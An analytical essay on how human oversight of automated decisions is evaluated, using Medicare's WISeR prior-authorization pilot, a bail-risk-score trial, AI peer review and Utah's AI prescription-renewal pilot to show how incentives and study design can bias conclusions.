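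Figures from Texas suggest that human reviewers can make a large difference. The companies' process initially approved 62 percent of requests, but the rate rose to 84 percent after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis described by the sleep-medicine society AASM. If both figures cover the same requests, reviewers reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals. It is unclear whether these reviewers were the clinicians who must confirm a refusal or people who reconsidered requests after doctors objected. In the second case, the clinicians would have confirmed many refusals that were later reversed.

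CMS also audits the companies' decisions and lowers the quality score for inaccurate ones. The score can reduce payment by at most 10 percent, which may be too little to deter wrong refusals. Suppose a company is paid for 1,000 refusals of stimulators, 150 of them wrong, and receives the lowest quality score. It earns $3.48 million. If it stopped making the wrong refusals and got the highest score, it would earn $3.29 million, about $194,000 less.

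CMS can impose stronger sanctions for poor performance by withholding payment altogether or removing a company from the pilot. Their effect depends on how readily CMS uses them, and CMS started the pilot to reduce spending, which refusals help it do.

The companies are not paid for refusals that a doctor gets overturned, and if an appeal succeeds after a company has been paid, CMS takes the money back. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. They can also appeal, but they must first provide the treatment without knowing whether Medicare will pay, then wait for it to deny the claim. When a doctor or patient gives up, the company keeps its payment even if the refusal was wrong.

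This weakens the safeguard considerably when the payment is large. Suppose refusing a doubtful stimulator request costs the company an extra $150 in clinicians' time, phone calls and resubmissions. At $3,870 for each refusal that stands, the company profits if more than about 4 percent of such refusals do. For cheaper services the payment would be smaller, so the cost of handling objections would discourage doubtful refusals more.

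CMS also allows a company only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request. The company cannot earn more by refusing the same request repeatedly, and it must pay for each new review, which gives it a reason to decide correctly the first time.

The participant guide limits this protection to 120 days. After that, CMS treats a request for the same patient and service as new for payment purposes, so a company could apparently earn a second payment by refusing the patient again. If it instead approves a request on day 130, it keeps the payment for the earlier refusal, even though the patient may have waited more than four months for treatment that met the criteria.

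Doctors who submit at least ten requests and have at least 90 percent of them approved qualify for an exemption from the process for a year or more. This should protect many careful doctors from needless review. But the company helps determine who qualifies, because its own refusals lower a doctor's approval rate. A doctor who submits ten requests still qualifies after one refusal, but not after two.

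### The first records

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. It published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of over 800 more in October. The October release included letters from CMS to four of the six companies. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes these letters.

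In early February, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Some had waited 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. Later that month CMS wrote to Zyter after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to providers or patients. CMS also told Innovaccer that its online portal was still not working after an extended deadline, and threatened to withhold payments if the company missed the deadlines for a correction plan. In March CMS told Virtix that providers had complained. Some of the company's decision letters were blank or unfinished, and its pattern of refusals made CMS doubt that it was following the program's rules.

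Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. It also said they followed a rushed start, about a month after the other companies started. The release contains no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

Most of these problems look more like the result of a hurried launch than of paying companies for refusals. The companies earn nothing from a late letter itself. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and had not been fully tested. CMS kept to the date, and Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the system was ready, which meant giving up the payments it would have earned from refusals.

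The refusal figures are harder to interpret. According to EFF, two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Innovaccer later reported approving about 80 percent of cases, in a presentation published by the Ohio State Medical Association (2026). It also reported dismissing about 22 percent of cases for reasons such as an ineligible provider. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so they must use different totals.

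All six companies work under the same payment rule, so that rule alone cannot explain why some refuse so much more than others. Their software, clinicians and local doctors may all differ. A high refusal rate also does not prove that a company is refusing necessary care. Private Medicare plans approve about 92 percent of requests nationally, but those requests cover a wide range of care, whereas CMS chose WISeR's services because it suspected waste. Independent clinicians could assess this more fairly by reviewing a random sample of each company's refusals and approvals without knowing which were which.

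There is some direct evidence that patients were harmed, and most of it comes from providers. In a survey about Innovaccer, providers described patients in severe pain who were waiting for approval, and one reported cases that had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. When the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April, it found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had once completed in about two weeks. Tahir describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer, Bill Curry, who spent ten hours on the road for one spinal injection because he had not known that he needed approval.

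Doctors and hospitals lose income when a company refuses a procedure, so they have their own reasons to criticise the pilot, but the delays they describe match the backlogs in CMS's letters. The letters do not show how many patients lost care they needed or what happened to them. EFF also sought records of tests for accuracy and bias, but it still describes the companies' AI systems as largely unknown. The main records listed on EFF's case page include a guide to how CMS audits the companies, but no audit results. Olsen (2026) reported in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* that Democrats in Congress also asked CMS for more data in June.

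In May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect. This makes it harder to describe the companies as merely supplying software to help Medicare's own reviewers, although GAO was addressing a legal question and did not find that the companies decide badly.

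### Who evaluates the pilot

Mathematica, a research company, won the contract to evaluate the WISeR pilot in December 2025. The contract is worth up to $12.0 million and pays the company's costs plus a fixed fee, according to contract records on HigherGov. Mathematica's payment therefore does not depend on how much WISeR saves, although CMS both runs the pilot and pays for its evaluation. Another research company, Westat, has a contract worth up to about $24.5 million to help implement and monitor the pilot, according to the same records.

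Section 1115A of the Social Security Act governs these pilots and sets conditions for expanding one. The health secretary must expect the expansion to reduce spending without lowering the quality of care, or to improve quality without raising spending. CMS's chief actuary must certify the effect on spending, and the secretary must determine that the expansion would not deny or limit benefits. None of these conditions requires separate evidence that the pilot's clinician reviewers catch wrongful refusals.

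The effect on spending will be easier to measure than the effect on patients. The first outside study, by Neprash and Barnett, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026, and *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises its results. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 7 percent in the pilot states and rose by 14 percent elsewhere. Other covered services fell by 22 percent in the pilot states and 4 percent elsewhere. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, so the review requirement probably caused much of the fall.

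The effect faded between the first and second quarters. The study also could not determine whether patients needed the treatment they went without, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop*. A program that refused only useless procedures and one that refused patients at random could both reduce use by 20 percent.

Evaluators also have to avoid crediting WISeR with unrelated savings. Skin substitutes, used to treat wounds, made up 83 percent of national spending on the services KFF studied. CMS cut their price nationwide on the day WISeR began and expects the cut to reduce spending on them by nearly 90 percent. Comparing spending in the pilot states before and after January 2026 would make WISeR look very successful even if the companies had approved every request. Comparing the pilot states with other states largely avoids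 this problem.

CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services in future years. According to EFF, a planning document from June 2025, six months before the launch, listed cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions.

In early December 2026 the WISeR pilot was still running, but its future was uncertain. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would bar federal spending on the pilot, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. Congress then passed a temporary funding law that left it in place. That law expires on December 11, and Democrats, who have led the attempts to end the pilot, take control of both chambers in January.

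### Buying software on the seller's evidence

A purchase can bias the evidence about human review even though most agencies that buy software do not pay the seller for refusing people. Before a purchase, the seller often has the only data on how well its system works. It can choose which results to present, and they may not address the buyer's question. When CMS invited companies to apply, it described the evidence for AI in prior authorization as "nascent". As evidence that AI could save labour and time, it cited a McKinsey estimate that AI could automate 50 to 75 percent of the manual work, and an insurer's report on its own pilot. A buyer could not learn from either source how many of the software's refusals are correct.

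A pilot on the buyer's own cases should be more informative, but the bidder often helps run it. Suppose an agency tries out software on 500 cases, and the software makes 40 errors. Experienced staff sent by the bidder to support the pilot correct 25 of those errors before the results reach the agency. The bidder may honestly regard this as ordinary technical support. The agency sees 15 errors, a rate of 3 percent, and concludes that it no longer needs its own reviewers, because it credits the software with the staff's corrections. After the sale the bidder's staff leave, and the error rate rises to 8 percent.

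Trade secrecy can make this hard to discover. A seller may keep its training data, test results or error rates confidential, and a contract may prevent the agency from publishing them. The agency then has to rely on summary figures that claimants and outside researchers cannot check. Secrecy can protect legitimate investments in a product, but an agency could still require the seller to disclose how many people worked on the pilot and what they corrected.

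The agency's own business case can add to the pressure. Suppose it plans to spend $1.5 million a year on software and save $2 million by removing reviewers, for a net saving of $500,000. If a later test shows that all the reviewers should stay, the purchase instead costs $1.5 million a year unless it brings some other benefit. The official who proposed it has to explain a $2 million gap in the budget. Robodebt's savings likewise entered the Australian budget before anyone had properly tested the method.

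An agency could avoid some of this pressure by preparing two business cases before the software is tested, one with human reviewers and one without. It would then know whether the software was worth buying even if people had to keep checking it. A seller could also quote a price for each arrangement, so that the agency could keep the reviewers without reopening the whole contract.

### Federal rules for high-impact AI

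The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for US federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. The first, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI and classifies it as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight.

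The agency that wants to use the system carries out the assessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, which offers some protection against an enthusiastic project team. But the reviewer and the project team may answer to the same leadership and depend on the same budget.

An agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI, can waive any of the minimum practices, including human oversight, for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish summaries. Cost alone is not a ground for a waiver, but an agency with a large backlog and too few reviewers could argue that human review obstructs its work.

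Pilots can be exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. Agencies should still follow the practices where practicable and let people choose whether to take part where possible. The exemption makes it easier to try a system and learn from the results. It also means an agency could test a system with little human oversight and then cite the lack of recorded errors as a reason to keep oversight low, even if nobody had been in a position to notice errors.

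The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing and directs agencies to seek contract terms that let them regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance. Such terms would help an agency check a seller's figures after the purchase, but some vendors work under other arrangements. The WISeR companies work under participation agreements, and CMS presented their share of averted spending as an alternative to the traditional way of acquiring services. Purchasing rules may therefore have little effect on the contracts that most directly reward a company for refusing people.

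## How the design of a study can decide its result

An agency that has already budgeted for savings can choose a study that is likely to give the answer it wants, then run it honestly and publish every figure. Economists have worked out how much a sponsor can gain this way, even when the reader knows exactly what the sponsor is doing.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the facts. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the findings truthfully. A sponsor who wants to remove human review is in a similar position. Suppose everyone initially sees a 30 percent chance that removal is safe, and a regulator will approve it once that chance reaches 50 percent. The regulator would refuse without a test, and would approve 30 percent of the time if a test always revealed the truth.

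The sponsor can do better with a lenient test that every safe system passes, but 3 in 7 unsafe systems pass too. If 30 of 100 systems are safe, all 30 pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. The regulator knows that only half the systems that pass are safe, but that is just enough for approval. The sponsor now gets approval 60 percent of the time without reporting anything false.

This test doesn't increase the number of correct decisions the regulator makes. Refusing every system would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the sponsor's test, the regulator correctly approves 30 systems and correctly refuses 40, for the same total of 70.

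In this example, the sponsor's best possible success rate is the starting belief divided by the belief the regulator requires. If the regulator required 75 percent confidence instead of 50, the rate would fall from 60 to 40 percent. At 90 percent confidence, it would be 33 percent, only slightly higher than with a fully revealing test.

People who want to keep review can do the same in reverse. Suppose the regulator starts 70 percent confident that removal is safe and would normally approve it. A staff association could propose a test so strict that every unsafe system fails and 3 in 7 safe ones fail too. The regulator would then keep review 60 percent of the time, although it is needed only 30 percent of the time.

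In the model, the sponsor has to report whatever the test finds, but relaxing this rule may change little. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the sponsor publicly chooses how much to find out and then reveals only some of the results, as long as others can verify what it reveals. A regulator who knows what the sponsor could have found can treat silence as bad news. The greater danger is that a regulator who does not know how lenient the test was will take a pass as stronger evidence than it is.

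A sponsor makes a real test more lenient or more strict through ordinary choices, many of which look reasonable on their own.

| Choice | How to favour removing review | How to favour keeping review | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Use overloaded reviewers | Use experts with plenty of time | Time per case differs from normal work |
| Case mix | Pick routine cases | Pick unusually hard cases | The mix differs from a normal month |
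| Reference standard | Show graders the software's answer first | Treat the reviewers' own decisions as correct | Records of what graders saw |
| Outcome | Count average accuracy | Count only an error typical of software | The plan and the report have different main outcomes |
| Length | End before reviewers have learned to use the software | End while reviewers are still fresh | Results by week are missing or still changing |
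| Margin | Accept a large worsening | Demand more precision than any trial can afford | Nobody gave a reason for the margin |
| Sample size | Use too few cases to reveal rare harm | Use too few cases for good software to pass | No calculation of the number needed |
| Stopping | Stop after a good run | Stop at the software's first serious error | The study misses its planned end date |
| Reporting | Publish the best site | Publish the worst failure | More sites ran than the report covers |

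Each trace can have an innocent cause, so it is a reason to ask questions and not proof of bias.

### Who plays the reviewer

Overloaded reviewers make a weak comparator, but a study can also go wrong by using people who are not reviewers. Many experiments on decisions with AI recruit crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to play the part of a judge or a doctor. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) examined how 97 such studies paid their participants. The researchers who ran the studies usually gave no reason for the amount. Forty-seven studies combined a basic payment with a bonus, while others paid only a flat fee, such as $2.50 for taking part.

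Participants paid a flat fee earn twice as much per hour by working twice as fast, and lose nothing by missing an error. An experiment that pays this way probably understates how many errors professional reviewers would catch. A bonus for each error found could have the opposite effect, because participants would gain by flagging anything doubtful. The high catch rate would be misleading unless the researchers also counted the correct decisions that participants overturned.

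Kaur and colleagues warn that money can replace the stakes of the decision as participants' main motive in these experiments. Their review covers studies published up to 2023 and is qualitative, so it cannot show how much pay changes the results. But a sponsor who cites such an experiment as evidence about caseworkers should at least be able to say how the participants earned their money.

### Comparing people, software and both

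The law or caution often rules out letting software decide by itself. A judge decided every case in the Dane County bail trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a method for comparing the judge alone, the risk score alone and both together.

They count mistaken releases and needless bail orders. The needless orders never show up in the records, but randomisation makes it possible to work out whether their number has changed.

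Suppose 2,000 people are split at random into two groups of 1,000, and the judge sees the score for only one group. About the same number in each group would behave well if released. The judge releases 700 of those people without the score and 730 with it. The judge therefore makes about 30 fewer needless bail orders with the score, even though nobody knows which orders are needless or how many there are in total.

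The method gives only a range for how many errors the score alone would have made. When the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, the researchers could see how that person behaved. When the judge set bail and the score recommended release, they could not see how the person would have behaved if released. This happened in 89 of the 943 cases that the judge decided without the score. Following the score in those cases would have avoided 89 of the judge's errors if all 89 people would have behaved well, and added 89 errors if all of them would have misbehaved. Data from the other group narrow this range, and it is small from the start when people and software rarely disagree.

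Researchers can also use such a trial to test software that no court has used, by running it on the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, a language model, and found that it would have ordered needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. Llama 3 is far behind current models, so the result is weak evidence about what a court could buy today. The method is still useful because an agency could compare a new system with its staff before giving it any power over real cases.

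### Which cases go in

The same software can have very different error rates in different samples. Suppose it gets 1 percent of routine cases wrong and 11 percent of complex ones, and one case in ten is complex. Its overall error rate is 2 percent. The measured rate would be 1 percent in a pilot with only routine cases and 6 percent in a pilot with equal numbers of each.

Sponsors often start where success is most likely, and may have good practical reasons to do so. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) describes Hunt Allcott's analysis of 111 trials of an energy-saving program that one company ran with local utilities across the United States. The early trials tended to be at sites where the program worked especially well, and its effect declined at later sites. The trials covered more than 8 million people, but the large sample could not correct the bias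 from how the company and the utilities had chosen the sites. An agency that first tries its software in the office with the tidiest records may face the same problem.

Bias can also enter when someone assigns cases to groups. In medical trials, some investigators held sealed envelopes up to the light to see which treatment the next patient would get. Kenneth Schulz and colleagues found that reported treatment effects were about 40 percent larger in trials that had not properly concealed the assignment. In an oversight assessment, a supervisor who can see which group the next case will go to could choose a messy file when it is the group they want to do badly.

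### What counts as the right answer

To count errors, a study needs a reference standard. If it treats the usual reviewer's decision as correct, it will record no reviewer errors and count every disagreement as a software error. Review will then look necessary even if the software was right in most of the disputed cases.

A study can also favour the software by showing its answers to the graders. If the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and graders who have seen its answers accept 30 of those errors as correct, the study will report an error rate of 2 percent instead of 5. Agreement figures, such as those from Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, are also hard to interpret because a doctor and a system can agree on the wrong answer.

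Academic peer review is a less obvious example. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference where a detection tool had labelled 21 percent of the reviews as AI-generated. They tested how well human and AI review scores predicted whether the conference accepted a paper. Given a randomly chosen accepted paper and a randomly chosen rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82 percent of the time and the higher average AI score 71 percent of the time.

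The comparison seems to favour human reviewers, but it is weak evidence about who judges papers more accurately. The people who decided on the papers could see the reviews, so the scores helped to produce the decisions used as the right answer. Human reviews were also about four times as common, so the human average for a paper usually rested on more reviews. It would therefore have predicted the decision better even if each human review was no better than an AI one.

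### What the study counts

The same conference debate shows how much a study's result depends on which outcome it measures. In 2026 AAAI, another AI conference, supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. In a large survey, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine quality criteria, but thought them more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues. An organiser who chose average approval as the main outcome could have recommended automation.

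Baumann and colleagues looked instead at whether reviewers offer different perspectives and whether authors can manipulate their scores, and AI reviewers did badly on these outcomes. In their simulations, AI reviews of the same paper were 8.7 percent more similar to one another than human reviews were. Having a language model rewrite a paper raised its AI review scores by 0.45 points on average without improving the science. Both choices of outcome are defensible, but neither directly measures what share of a paper's serious flaws the reviewers find.

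In decisions about people, average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose that in 10,000 cases a reviewer prevents one wrongful eviction but causes five small delays. Average accuracy falls because there are four more errors, but most people would want to keep that reviewer.

In the bail trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues varied how much a needless bail order counted, from 0.01 to 100 times as much as a mistaken release. For new violent crime, the judge alone did better than the score at any weight from 0.35 upwards. For failure to appear, the judge was clearly better only from 1.63 upwards. At lower weights the data were inconclusive, and the score did not come out ahead at any weight tested. If both errors count equally, this test is inconclusive for failure to appear, but the same paper elsewhere counts it among the outcomes on which the score did worse, so anyone citing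 the trial could report either finding.

### How long the study runs

Reviewers change as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, distinguish three effects:

- The *immediate effect* is the change in results when a person first gets the software's help.
- The *habituation effect* is the further change that comes from having used it all along.
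- The *skilling effect* appears when someone loses the software after using it for a while. They may decide worse than a person who never had it, because they are out of practice, or better, because they learned from it.

The full effect of introducing the software is the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. A short trial mostly measures the immediate effect. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of people deciding with the help of an algorithm, and only 51 of them examined how repeated use changed the results.

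In an invented example, software makes yes-or-no recommendations that are right 90 percent of the time. At first, reviewers follow 70 percent of its recommendations, right or wrong alike. They therefore stop 30 percent of the software's errors, and 66 percent of final decisions are correct. After several months, they follow 90 percent of both right and wrong recommendations. They then stop only 10 percent of the errors, but 82 percent of final decisions are correct because they also overrule fewer correct recommendations. A sponsor could truthfully report the 16-point rise in accuracy, and an opponent the two-thirds fall in the share of errors caught.

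Randomising each case separately, as the Dane County trial did, can also distort the result, because reviewers who get the software's help in a random half of their cases have less chance to get used to it than they would in everyday use. In the model of automation bias that Wang and Baiocchi use, the reviewers in the example would settle at 80 percent agreement with the software instead of 90. The trial would measure a catch rate of 20 percent, twice what the agency would get after adopting the software for every case, and would understate the accuracy of the final decisions by 8 points. An earlier analysis of the Dane County data found no sign that one case affected the next, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

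In one proposed trial, some reviewers always have the software, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. Comparing reviewers who have just started using it with those who have never had it shows its immediate effect. Comparing long-term users with those who have just started shows the effect of habituation.

Such a trial, however, needs many reviewers. In simulations of automation bias with strong habituation, it needed at least about 175 reviewers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than a trial that randomised each case. With weak habituation, it needed about 3,700. Half of the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 decision-makers or fewer. A smaller agency could still report its results week by week, which would at least show whether they were still changing when the pilot ended.

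### How much worse is acceptable

No study can prove that two arrangements have exactly the same error rate. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new arrangement is worse by less than an agreed amount, the *non-inferiority margin*. The number of cases needed in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*z*_α + *z*_β)² / δ²

Here *p* is the error rate and δ is the margin. The value of *z*_α depends on the accepted risk of passing a system that is worse by the full margin, and *z*_β depends on the desired chance of passing a system that is just as good. With a 2.5 percent risk and an 80 percent chance, the values are 1.96 and 0.84.

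Suppose people and software both make errors in 2 percent of cases. A trial with a margin of half a percentage point then requires about 12,300 cases in each group. With a margin of 2 points, it requires only about 770, which makes it a sixteenth of the size and far cheaper. But under the wider margin, any error rate up to 4 percent, double the original rate, counts as acceptable. In an agency that makes a million decisions a year, that could mean 20,000 more wrong decisions.

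Software that made errors in 3 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for people, would pass the cheaper trial about one time in four. The sponsor could then announce, correctly in the technical sense, that the software was "non-inferior" to human review, and few readers would look up the margin. A margin of two percentage points also sounds small next to an accuracy of 98 percent. Its size is clearer as a share of the current error rate, because the margin is 100 percent of that rate.

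Someone who wants to keep review can insist on a margin of a tenth of a point, which would require about 308,000 cases in each group. The demand sounds like ordinary caution, but many agencies could never run a trial that large, so review would stay whether or not it did any good.

The formula also applies only if the cases are independent, and cases decided by the same person tend to have similar results. If each reviewer handles 100 cases and the correlation between the results of those cases is 0.01, the trial needs about twice as many cases as the formula gives.

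### How many cases are enough

A small trial can favor either side. Suppose the two sides agree on the strict margin of half a point but can afford only 770 cases per group. Software exactly as good as human review then has about a 10 percent chance of passing. A party that wanted to keep review could confidently agree to the trial and later say that the software was unproven.

A sponsor who wants to remove review can avoid setting a margin and run an ordinary test for a difference. Suppose each group has 200 cases, with four errors in the reviewers' group and eight in the software's group. The error rate has doubled, but in groups this small the difference is not statistically significant. The sponsor could truthfully report that the study found no significant difference, and many readers would conclude that the software was just as good.

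Severe errors are often so rare that a pilot records none. Statisticians then use the *rule of three*, which says that if a study finds no severe errors in *n* independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The rule works because, if the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*n*.

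Finding no serious errors in 500 cases is still compatible with an error rate of 0.6 percent. At that rate, an agency that handles 200,000 cases a year would have 1,200 serious errors. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error. The same limit applies to claims about human reviewers. If reviewers turned no correct decisions into serious errors during a pilot of 500 cases, they might still do so in 0.6 percent of cases.

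More data will not help if a study has no way to detect serious errors. The rule of three holds only if someone would have noticed such an error, which may well be untrue in a pilot that relies on complaints.

### When to stop and what to report

Results vary by chance during a study, so anyone who can choose when to stop has some control over the result. Suppose an evaluator tests for a difference at five equally spaced points, uses the ordinary 5 percent threshold each time and stops as soon as a result is significant. If there is no difference, the chance of finding one anyway rises to about 14 percent. Some statistical methods account for early looks at the data, but the evaluator has to plan them before the study begins.

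Opponents of automation can also stop a trial too early. If they end it after the software's first serious error, they will never learn whether the reviewers would have made two by the planned end date. Stopping may still be right when people are in danger, but the stopping rule should then cover serious errors in both groups.

A sponsor can also choose which results to report. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, analysed what happens when someone collects many results and shows only the best ones. Suppose a vendor tests its software in ten offices and publishes only the highest accuracy. If the results vary around the true accuracy by chance alone, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the highest of the ten will be about 3 points too high on average. A buyer who thinks the vendor tested only one office will overrate the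 software by that amount.

A buyer who knows there were ten offices can subtract the 3 points. The corrected figure is more reliable than a result from one office picked at random, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points instead of 2. Di Tillio and colleagues proved that when the scatter follows a bell curve, more selection always helps a reader who correctly allows for it. If very high results are more common, as in an exponential distribution, selection makes the evidence worse even for this reader. In the example, the standard deviation would rise to about 2.5 points, because the best result would depend more on one office's luck.

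All of this requires the buyer to know how many tests the vendor ran and how chance affects the results. Buyers seldom do, though they can at least ask for the number of tests or require the vendor to register each one in advance. In this model, if the buyer knows how many results exist and the vendor is free to show them all, the vendor has little reason to hide any, because the buyer will assume the missing ones are bad.

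The effect of selection also depends on how much evidence the decision-maker demands. In the simpler model of their 2017 paper, Di Tillio and colleagues found that a demanding evaluator is worse off when researchers pick favourable subjects or report only favourable outcomes. An evaluator who approves unless the evidence is very bad can benefit when researchers pick favourable subjects, because a failure on those subjects is especially convincing.

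*Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* tested this kind of model in the laboratory by giving volunteers the roles of researcher and evaluator. The researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory predicted, and they always benefited from being able to do so, although in theory it should sometimes have hurt them. The evaluators departed more from the theory. Those who leaned towards approval or were roughly neutral still benefited from the manipulation, but those who leaned against approval did worse. If officials behave the same way, selective evidence will most harm those who are reluctant to remove human review and ask for a study to settle their doubts.

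## When the vendor supplies the graders: AI prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing whether its AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, and doctors who work with the company grade the results. Doctronic runs a free chatbot for health questions and sells video visits with doctors for $39. Since January 2026, adults in Utah have been able to ask its AI for another 30-, 60- or 90-day supply of a medicine they already take.

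The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or the pill bottle. The software compares the prescription with the patient's record in Surescripts, a network that tracks which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health, and the software either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances or injections. The AI may not start a new treatment or change an existing one.

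State and federal laws technically don't allow AI to renew prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it will not intervene. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, runs a program for such waivers, often called a sandbox. The office and the agency that regulates an industry can agree to suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time.

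### How the doctors' role shrinks

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed contract despite its title. The parties signed it in October 2025, more than two months before the state announced the pilot. It sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
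|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Some accounts put the first threshold at 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, but the agreement twice sets it at 250 patients, which is a much lower bar because the list covers many classes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10 percent sample in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision in that phase and leaves sampling until phase three. The director of the Office can amend the plan in writing, so practice could still differ from the current terms.

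The agreement lists several benchmarks for moving between phases, including how often doctors agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a doctor. State officials have promised that phase two won't begin until the AI shows "consistent safety" in phase one, but the agreement doesn't commit them or the company to a pass mark on any benchmark. If doctors agreed with the AI 91 percent of the time, people could therefore disagree about whether that justified moving to the next phase.

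By phase three, most renewals will carry the name of a doctor who has not looked at them. In the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to discipline a company doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber, although patients can still sue.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. In the other 9 percent they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed these objections. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either doctor approved it, 97 percent of the recommended renewals were appropriate.

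Of the cases the AI passed on, doctors thought it was right to do so in 69 percent and overly cautious in 31 percent.

For 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows. The AI recommends 720 renewals, and the first doctor approves 655 and objects to 65. The second doctor overrules 43 of the objections and upholds 22. The AI escalates the other 280 requests, 193 of them rightly and 87 needlessly. By the first doctor's judgement alone, the AI chose correctly in about 848 of the 1,000 cases, or 85 percent. That is lower than either of the figures for renewals because it includes the needless escalations, which take up patients' time but are usually much less dangerous than a wrong renewal.

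The doctors evidently did not approve everything they reviewed. But they knew what the AI had recommended, or at least were reviewing its decisions, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor could easily miss it too, and the case would count as agreement.

### What the 97 percent means

The second doctors overruled about two thirds of the objections. Some of those objections were probably unnecessary, and a second opinion is a sensible way to handle a disputed case. But the published procedure included no second review of renewals that the first doctor had approved, so second opinions could raise the score but not lower it.

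The approval rate would have gone up even if the second opinions had been worthless. If the second doctor had tossed a coin for each objection, they would have approved four or five of the nine disputed renewals in every 100 recommended, and the company could have reported that a doctor approved about 95 percent.

To see what a symmetrical check might find, suppose a second doctor had looked at all 100, and that first and second doctors are equally strict on average. In six cases the first doctor objected and the second approved. With equally strict doctors, there should be about six more in which the first approved and the second objected. The same 100 recommendations then give three different scores:

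| What counts as agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| At least one of two doctors approves | 97 |
| One doctor approves | 91 |
| Both doctors approve | 85 |

A third doctor could decide the 12 cases in which the first two disagree, which would put the final score between 85 and 97. The 85 is an estimate that assumes the first and second doctors were equally strict. The true figure could be different if the second doctors were more lenient, or if they knew a colleague had already objected and they felt some pressure to settle the matter.

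Doctronic could have tested this cheaply. It already needed 65 second opinions for every 1,000 requests. Adding a random tenth of the approvals would have required about 66 more, and mixing the two groups would have kept the second doctors from knowing which cases were in dispute. If the estimate above is right, the second doctors would have objected to about four of the added 66. That is too few to give a precise rate, but enough to show that the 97 percent figure was incomplete.

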